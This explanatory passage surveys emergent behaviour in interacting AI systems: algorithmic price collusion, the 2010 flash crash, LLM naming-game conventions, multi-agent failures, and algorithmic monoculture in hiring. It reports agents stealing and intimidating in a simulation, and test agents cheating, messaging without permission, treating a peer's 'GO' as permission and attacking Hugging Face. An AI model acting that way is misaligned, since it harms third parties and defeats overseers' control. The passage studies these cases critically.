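Over 1,000 runs, the programs ended up with 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made compared with competing firms. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

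### What happens after a price cut

Economists count high prices as collusion only if a threat makes undercutting unprofitable. To look for such a threat among the programs, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period.

The price both programs most often settled on was 1.78. When one program was forced to cut its price from that level, its rival lowered its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. In most runs, prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The program that had undercut lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of all runs.

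Three further results support the idea that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish price cuts, priced almost competitively. The extra profit shrank to 16% when the programs gave much less weight to the future. After a small forced cut, both programs went below the forced price before raising their prices again. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system that was only returning to its resting point would probably not do this.

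### Slow learning

With mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites a market where prices change about once an hour, a rate at which a million periods would take 114 years. The paper attributes part of the delay to random pricing, because a program whose rival still sets prices at random has no punishment to learn from.

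Learning by trial and error is also expensive. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), which repeats the experiment, argues that in many industries, a real firm that experimented this much would go bankrupt or replace its managers.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train programs in simulations before using them. But training against one rival transfers poorly to another. When the researchers paired programs from different runs, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

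Faster algorithms weaken the objection further. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* finds that more advanced programs can learn to collude much sooner in the same market, though only in some runs. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes an experiment in which programs based on neural networks also learned faster but ended with slightly lower profits. When one of these programs faced an ordinary Q-learning program, it exploited its slower rival instead of colluding.

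### Punishment or incomplete learning

The programs may also keep prices high because they have not learned that a lower price would earn more. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in nearly the same market and then stopped the learning. They confirmed that prices were high and that forcing one program to cut its price led to a price war and then a recovery. But the same thing happened in 960 pairs when they forced a program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from any starting point, so a recovery after a price cut is weak evidence of why the rival responded.

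They also calculated the best possible strategy against each program. The one-period price cut in the original test was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best strategy, which the programs had never found, raised profits by 17.5% on average.

This seems to contradict the original experiment, in which both programs played a best response in about half the runs and lost an average of only 0.2% by not doing so. Part of the difference comes from how the loss is measured, because 0.2% is the loss from a single badly chosen price. The same loss repeated every period adds up to about 4% at the programs' discount rate. The rest of the difference may come from training, such as the fixed number of periods in the newer study.

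Other work cited by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso supports the same conclusion. Short-sighted programs priced competitively once they could also learn from what their other prices would have earned, and some programs that had no way to punish a rival still reached high prices. Calvano and colleagues responded in a later paper by distinguishing "spurious" high prices, caused by poor learning, from "genuine" collusion. They classed their own results as genuine because their programs reacted to price cuts and because the weight the programs gave to future profits affected their prices.

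Simulations have therefore established well that pricing programs can reach high prices, but not that they sustain those prices by punishing rivals that cut theirs. Customers pay the same either way, but the difference affects how long the high prices would last. If the programs have merely overlooked a profitable price cut, a firm that buys better software could find it and start a price war.

### German petrol stations

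The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues did not know which stations used it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) they looked for sudden, lasting shifts in signs of automation, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to a rival. Most of these shifts came at about the time the software spread.

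A station might adopt software because its local market is already changing, which would make the software look responsible for higher margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption decisions at a brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions around one station.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after fuel stations adopted pricing software, but not at stations without local competitors. If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, those stations should have gained too. In areas with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did, which would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to just over 10.

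This pattern suggests that the effect comes from programs interacting with one another. It doesn't show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts, had stopped looking for better prices or were following rules that people had written. Adoption was also inferred, so some stations may be in the wrong group. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about how much of a threat self-learning programs pose in other markets.

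### Language models as price setters

A large language model needs no lengthy training in a particular market, which removes much of the objection about slow learning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two such models in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each model was instructed in ordinary language to maximise long-term profit, and after every period it received both firms' prices and its own sales. The instructions did not mention retaliation or that the competitor was also a machine, and the models could not exchange messages (the next section covers agents that can). They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

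Small changes in the wording of the model's instructions made a large difference. One set repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both produced high prices, but the first brought profits close to monopoly levels.

The models wrote out their reasoning before setting a price, and under the first instructions they more often wrote about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected the price, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced the model's reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding a price war. The model then charged substantially more. Prices also tended to stay low for several periods after a competitor set a low price. This pattern is consistent with punishment for undercutting, but it doesn't show that undercutting would have been unprofitable.

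In the August 2026 version of the paper, the main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and when the firms used different pricing agents. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found related behaviour in a market where firms choose how much of several products to sell. The models divided the products between themselves without being told to, which reduced competition.

These markets are simulated, but companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace among the adopters. They also cite a 2026 study in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms, although the two groups may differ in many other ways.

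### High prices without an agreement

Economists call it *tacit collusion* when firms keep prices high without communicating. Competition law mostly deals with agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Both allow a firm to watch its rivals' prices and respond independently. Two petrol stations whose pricing programs learn only from each other's displayed prices would therefore probably break neither rule, even if drivers pay what a cartel would charge.

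An illegal agreement between competitors remains illegal when they use software to carry it out. There are also more grounds for legal action when competitors share information through one supplier (a later section covers firms that rely on the same model). In 2024, the US Justice Department announced a lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords (press release listed in *The Illusion of Collusion*, 2024). The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data, which it used in its recommendations.

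Officials also expect firms to understand their pricing tools. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." This expectation could make careless use of AI harder to defend when an agreement is in question, but it does not make tacit collusion an offence.

Extending the law to tacit collusion would require a way to identify it and a remedy. High prices can have innocent causes, such as rising costs, and a court can hardly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand the pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which they could not do with human managers.

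Such a test would need both firms' programs. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had not trained together, and kept learning switched off, the rise in prices above the competitive level shrank by 80%. An investigator who tested one firm's program against an unfamiliar rival could therefore miss the problem. Checking a language model's instructions would not be enough either, because the wording that raised prices most was only an instruction to pursue long-term profit.

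### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can push prices down within minutes, much faster than the months that pricing programs may take to push them up. By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, worries about Europe's economy had unsettled American markets. According to the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official report by the US futures and securities regulators, share indices already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered.

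The crash began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. A mutual fund company, identified by the Los Angeles Times (2010) as Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling shares. Its program was set to sell about 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of this size had taken more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

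| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini has fallen 5.1% and buy orders have shrunk to under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and starts to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
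| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

At first, fast automated traders and other buyers absorbed the sales. Some bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. As buyers became scarce, the fast traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes this "hot potato" trading, which involved 27,000 contracts.

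The selling program responded to this extra volume by selling more. If each contract it sold changed hands *n* times within a minute, the program would sell another 0.09 × *n* contracts in response. The loop gain would be 0.45 for *n* = 5 and above 1 for *n* = 12. These values of *n* are invented, but actual volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its earlier level. Such a rule becomes dangerous when the same contracts keep circulating, even if it looks cautious in a market full of real buyers.

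### Disagreements about the cause

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used trading records that identified each account and concluded that high-frequency traders, the 16 fastest and most active accounts, made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders rarely held more than 4,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. They also behaved much as they had on the previous three days, often taking the last contracts available at a price just before it moved. This speeds up small price changes on a calm day, and it accelerated the fall during the crash.

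The official report puts more emphasis on the selling program. According to FOW, however, the program sold 35,000 contracts during the fall, while all sellers of this kind sold a net 80,000. Euromoney's *Securities trading* says some people in the industry were unconvinced by the official explanation. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, said there was "no one culprit". In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, with placing large fake sell orders that they said had contributed to the crash. The following year, he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders.

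The explanations are compatible if the sale, the fake orders and the fast trading all reduced the same limited supply of buyers. It is harder to establish how much each contributed, because the official report drew partly on Kirilenko and colleagues' early results, so the two accounts are not independent, and outside researchers cannot check the confidential data.

### How a trading halt acts on the loop

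During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry them out (IFM, 2011). Without trades, the selling program had no new volume to follow, and no new price could trigger *stop-loss orders*, standing instructions to sell when a price falls to a certain level. The pause briefly interrupted this reinforcing loop and gave a slower balancing loop, in which buyers respond to a low price, time to take effect.

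Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses of this kind when orders become badly unbalanced, followed by a coordinated reopening. They prefer pauses to a tax on fast trading because they expect fast traders to pass the tax on to slower ones.

A halt in one market may not protect the others. The E-mini began to recover at 2:45, but many individual shares kept falling as stop-loss orders met too few buyers. Later that month, the SEC was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far.

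Halts can also create a reinforcing loop if traders expect one and hurry to sell before it starts. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days, amid complaints that they had encouraged such a rush. The E-mini's pause carried less of this risk because it lasted only five seconds, so a trader who failed to sell beforehand risked little by waiting.

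## Group behaviour among language-model agents

The price-setting models in the last section interacted only through prices, but many newer systems let language models write to one another. An *agent* is a language model that can act through software, for example by running code or sending messages. In a *multi-agent system*, several agents share messages, stored notes or parts of a task. One agent's output becomes part of another's context, so the kind of loop that forms in some long chatbot conversations can also form across a group of agents.

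### Copying and passing on mistakes

Suppose five agents answer the same question and each would be right 80% of the time. If they work independently and take a majority vote, the group is right 94% of the time. If the other four repeat the first agent's answer, the group is right only 80% of the time. Each agent is as accurate as before, but the group looks more certain because it is unanimous.

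Agents can also work in a chain, each building on the last one's output. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and nobody corrects earlier mistakes, the final result is right about 77% of the time. An engineer can calculate this accumulation of error from tests of single agents, but not the loss from copying, which depends on how agents respond to one another.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, agents late in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

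### A naming game for language models

Copying can also produce habits that nobody chose. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2025, studied this with the *naming game*, a standard model of how groups come to share a word. Each group had 24 copies of one language model. At every step, the software picked two copies at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Each copy gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not.

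Each agent saw only its own last five rounds. The instructions described a game between two players and did not mention a group, so no agent had a reason to seek wider agreement.

Early matches were rare, but agents tended to repeat a letter after a match and switch to their partner's after a mismatch. A letter that became slightly more common was therefore matched more often, which made agents repeat it more. This reinforcing loop continued until the whole group used one letter. Groups using three of the four models tested agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth round of play across the group, while those using Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement.

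### A bias that appears in company

Ten equally good letters should each win about equally often, but some won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. In some cases, individual agents already preferred the winning letter. When the whole alphabet was available, agents overwhelmingly picked A, and so did the group. But with the ten letters used in the main experiment, groups running on Llama 2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had favourites, even though single agents showed no significant preference on their first move.

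To find the source, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and measured what a Llama 3.1 agent chose after different histories.

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it picks M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| One round (average of the four possible histories) | 48.7% |
| Two mismatches, having played M and then Q | 84.8% |
| Two mismatches, having played Q and then M | 54.9% |
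| Two rounds (average of the eight likeliest histories) | 56.3% |

The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from 50%. The bias appears in the third round and comes mostly from agents that have failed to match twice. Their two histories are mirror images, so the percentages would add up to 100 if the model treated the letters alike. They add up to almost 140, and this excess accounts for nearly four fifths of the overall lean towards M. As agents with more experience favour M, the others meet it more often, which reinforces the lean.

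Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that the collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. That is true in practice, but the table describes a single agent, so a tester who supplied the right history could have found the bias without running a group. It is hard to know which histories to try because, with a memory of five rounds, there are 1,024 full histories for two letters and 10 billion for ten. Running the group shows which of them occur.

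### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added a *committed minority*, agents that always used the other letter. The group settled into a mixture of the two letters unless the minority exceeded a certain number, in which case everyone switched to the minority's letter.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended on which letter the group had settled on. Overturning a letter that the group tended to favour took more agents, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. The threshold also varied between models, from 2% of the group for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

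The range somewhat exaggerates the difference between models, because the Llama 3 groups had 48 agents with a memory of only three rounds. But 2% of 48 is a single agent, so if agents in a real product were this easily influenced, one faulty or hostile participant could change the behaviour of all the others. The experiment cannot show whether real products have this weakness, because agents choosing between two meaningless letters have no reason to resist.

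Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may simply be repeating published research on such games. They described the game ten times to each of 14 models. Most recognised it as a coordination game and said the best move after a match is to repeat the same choice. They also point out that the simulation's rules favour a letter that has just produced a match, which makes agreement unsurprising.

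In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models they questioned all assumed a single opponent. If every agent had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorised rule about repeating successes also would not explain why a minority can reverse a settled convention.

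The reply is convincing about the bias and the reversals, which are the more interesting results. Agreement alone is weak evidence of anything new, because a simple mathematical model without language also produces it. Whether agents learned to coordinate from textbooks matters little for safety, since they would coordinate either way. The objection is a bigger problem for researchers who want to use such agents as stand-ins for people.

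### How multi-agent software fails

Most companies use several agents to get a job done, and these systems often fail for more ordinary reasons. The best-known survey of such failures is by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they annotated more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of each group, based on over 200 records, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) names most of the types.

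| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design and specification | 41.8% | An agent ignores its task or role, repeats a finished step or loses track of the conversation |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or does not ask about an unclear request |
| Checking the result | 21.3% | An agent stops too early, or approves work after a poor check or none |

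Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not fix all of these failures, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. Better organisation may not be enough either. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, covering five frameworks and 150 tasks. In that version, clearer roles and better coordination did not solve the problem.

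Many of the listed failures, such as repeating a step or stopping too early, could happen to one agent working alone. The shares therefore don't show how much harm comes from putting agents together. Measuring that would require giving the same tasks to a single agent. *MASLab* (2025) reports a more basic problem in a program called AgentVerse running on a fairly small model. On two of three sets of questions, more than half the failures happened because the model did not write its output in the required format.

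A newer classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), focuses on what agents tell one another but covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. Agents may communicate just as badly in many successful runs.

Other researchers have classified the risks to society from many interacting agents, including agents that belong to different owners. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes three ways for a group to fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In conflict, their goals clash. In collusion, they cooperate against somebody else's interests, and the report uses the German petrol stations as a case. It also lists seven conditions that make failure more likely:

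- information that only some agents have;
- networks that spread problems;
- selection pressures that favour bad behaviour;
- unstable dynamics, such as feedback loops;
- difficulties with trust and binding commitments;
- goals or abilities that belong to the group rather than to any member;
- security weaknesses that exist only in groups.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, by researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, uses two imagined scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare, to group risks and examine which types of emergent behaviour produce them. For example (this one is not from the paper), thousands of home batteries might all charge when electricity is cheap and so create a new peak in demand. The researchers also devised "Agentology", a system of diagrams showing who interacts with whom. Imagined scenarios can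 help a designer notice a risk, but they can't show how likely it is.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* is Emergence AI's own account of a simulation in which agents lived together for about two weeks in 2026. The simulation had five towns of ten agents. Each town had the same set of roles, such as engineer and conflict mediator, and the towns differed only in the underlying model. Agents had to act to earn energy and died without it. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software included actions such as punching, intimidating and setting fires.

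| Model behind the agents | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The world ended after about 4 days |
| Mixture of models | 352 | Seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still rising at the end |

The Claude agents had no recorded crimes in a town of their own, but in the mixed town they intimidated others and stole. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can pick up unsafe norms from its neighbours, and that safety is therefore a property of the whole "ecosystem".

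The Claude agents may instead have been defending themselves, or competing for energy with neighbours that took more than their share. To tell these explanations apart, the company could place Claude agents first among peaceful neighbours running on other models, then among neighbours that follow a fixed script for stealing.

The evidence is also thin. Emergence AI says it ran each set-up "several times" and saw the same broad pattern, but it does not say how many times, and all the figures come from one run. It says it is not making causal claims about the models. Crime in the mixed town levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, so this is weak support for Emergence AI's suggestion that mixing models may have limited the escalation.

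The company concludes that developers need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning safeguards mathematically proved to work as specified, but these were not tested in any of the five towns. The company builds software for running groups of agents, so it may have a commercial interest in this advice.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which had no valid solution. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but some found a place to leave messages for one another. Many then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

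*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the group grew. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

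The agents divided the work. One became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on, so 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had work that traced back to it. The agents also developed conventions. They began their messages with the same two letters, which put the messages at the top of a list, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. These conventions had a practical use, unlike the letters in the naming game.

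Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of completing their task but would give the others information. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent's message changing what another did. An agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not cause unauthorised harm, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and continued. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Coordination also broke down at times. In one case, an agent's activity blocked a queue that others needed, and the agent ignored their requests to pause.

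The group also spread a mistake. Many agents had already obtained the correct answer to their task by a forbidden route, but the agents warned one another that the scoring system would reject it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did nothing for their scores. Because the agents copied one another, hundreds could act on a wrong assumption that any of them might have made alone.

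Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. This rate can't be generalised to all such agents, because most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched never used the board. Those that did had often received an impossible task and were already looking for ways to cheat.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the incident. METR warns that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how well coordinated the group was. The basic counts are more reliable than details such as who organised whom.

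### What a test of one agent could have shown

OpenAI lists four patterns behind the incident: cheating to get a better score, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. A test of one agent could have revealed the first two. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. A tester who gave one agent an unsolvable task and watched closely might well have seen it start to cheat.

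The other two patterns require other agents, or at least the appearance of them. A tester could simulate this by leaving a stranger's note where a single agent would find it, or by answering the agent's doubts with a message saying "GO". This would resemble the invented histories in the naming game and cost much less than running a thousand agents. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams, which makes it partly a trait of the individual model. It reviewed its records and found that such communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.

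But the tester would have to think of the note first, and one agent's response would not show how fast a group grows or what its members can do together. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It also says that much of the coordination may have been a distraction, and that the agents never found a general way to deceive the scoring system during the period it studied.

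A sceptic could attribute all these results to prompts, artificial settings or ordinary errors, and prompts do matter. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, though the company measured this itself, on a test it created after the incident. This suggests that the set-up contributed a great deal, but the incident still matters because OpenAI did run its agents in the riskier set-up. In the naming game, by contrast, biased agreement also appeared with two other styles of prompt and with random strings in place of letters.

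The criticism that the settings are artificial applies most to Emergence World, where the designers supplied both the scarcity and the means of violence. It hardly applies to the Hugging Face incident, which began in a test but damaged a real company's security.

Ordinary errors probably explain much of what Cemri and colleagues recorded. They do not explain the naming game, in which neither letter is a mistake, or why hundreds of agents turned to the same target within a day. To measure how much being in a group affected the agents' behaviour at Hugging Face, researchers would have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without a message board. METR could not do this because OpenAI had cut off access to the main model after the incident.

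## Many decisions that rest on the same model

The agents in the Hugging Face incident acted on the same mistake because they read one another's messages. Companies that never communicate can also make the same mistakes if they rely on the same model.

If three employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject her is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they instead use the same model and it scores her the same way each time, the chance is 10%.

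| Employers that accept her | Independent errors | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 90% |
| 2 | 24.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0% |
| None | 0.1% | 10% |

In both cases, an average of 2.7 employers accept her, and each employer's own accuracy test shows a 10% error rate. Only someone who compared the three employers' decisions about the same people would see the difference.

Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) defines it as many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. The similarity can come from sharing a model, a supplier or training data, including web text that earlier models have contaminated. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports that sharing training data made outcomes more alike, but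 sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed effects.

### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

Monoculture can also lower the overall quality of decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

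Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the error models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let the factor be 0.5 for the staff and 0.46 for the algorithm. The staff then put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm's average hire is worth:

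| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 61.8 instead of the 62.1 it got when neither did. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

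The firm that hires second bears the loss. The algorithm raises the value of the first hire from 71.4 to 73.6 but lowers the value of the second from 52.7 to 50. When both firms use the same ranking, the second firm takes the runner-up and loses the chance to spot a strong candidate whom the first overlooked, as it might with its own ranking.

The general result requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better, on average, than the runner-up on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Then, however accurate the firms' staff are, there is some algorithm more accurate than they are that both firms will choose even though hiring gets worse overall.

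This does not apply to every algorithm. In the example, the paradox appears only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. At 61%, hiring improves. The loss is also small, about half a percent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a later proof that when firms choose their methods freely, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best possible, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

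Firms that rely on the same score can lose more if they all interview the top scorers, because they compete for a few people and ignore the rest. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms take this competition into account. For example, a small company that expects to lose the top scorers to a famous one could interview people further down the list.

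### People whom every system fails

A small average loss can hide a large loss for a few people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for such people in a three-year audit of commercial services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The audit ran three services on each of 11 datasets. The table compares how often all three failed together with how often they would have if their errors were independent.

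| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three services | All fail, if independent | All fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Reading emotion in faces (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Judging the sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

In many of the datasets, both rivals also failed on about half of the cases that the most accurate service got wrong, so a customer who left that service after an error would often find no better alternative.

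Improvements rarely fixed the cases that all three services got wrong. When one service improved, only 10% of the cases it corrected were ones that both others got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have fixed. Amazon's sentiment service reduced its error rate by 2.5% between 2020 and 2021. It corrected 78 cases that all three services had got wrong, but its new errors created another 78 such cases.

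Some cases are inherently harder, such as blurred X-rays, which are difficult for both a radiologist and an AI to read. Toups and colleagues found more joint failures on faces that human labellers disagreed about, but also some on faces that nearly all of them labelled the same way. For difficulty alone to explain the results, about a quarter of cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average, which the researchers consider extreme. They could not test whether the services shared training data or components, because the companies disclose too little.

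People also make shared errors. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists were both right or both wrong more often than two AI models were. For the darkest skin, however, the models' joint failures exceeded the rate expected if their errors were independent by 8.2%, while for the lightest skin they were 1.5% below it. The dermatologists' joint failures did not differ significantly by skin colour. Replacing doctors with models might therefore reduce shared errors overall but concentrate the remaining ones on patients with dark skin.

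### Four million applications through one supplier

Bommasani and colleagues conducted the first large study of rejections shared across employers in real hiring. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database, then recommended applicants who resembled the employees. The researchers count "do not recommend" as a rejection because employers with thousands of applicants rarely consider people in that group.

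Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. As a rough comparison, independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 41.8% would reject about 3% of people from all four positions and 0.02% from all ten. The researchers calculated their baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed share was higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

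The employers seldom used exactly the same model, although 42 models served more than one company. But pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so an applicant who played badly once could be judged on those results in every application she made during that period.

The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models to see whether rejected people had any chance elsewhere. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people with usable results. But people do not apply for every job. In a simulation of more realistic searches, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

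For contrast, the study reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejection by every employer was about as common as it would be if the employers had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the additional common rejections may therefore be distinctive of screening by one supplier. But Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be equally appealing, so there were no weak ones for every employer to reject. Real applicants differ, and employers with separate methods would still tend to turn down the same unqualified people. The study did not measure how many rejections were mistakes, so it cannot show how much of the pattern comes from sharing a supplier.

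The records also show how a supplier's overall figures can hide disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio of these rates, 0.90, passes the usual American test, which looks for ratios below 0.8. But when each position was tested separately, 10.6% failed the test for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* calls for more independent studies of such tools. A single employer could not have done this study, because it sees only its own applicants.

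### Language models that give the same wrong answer

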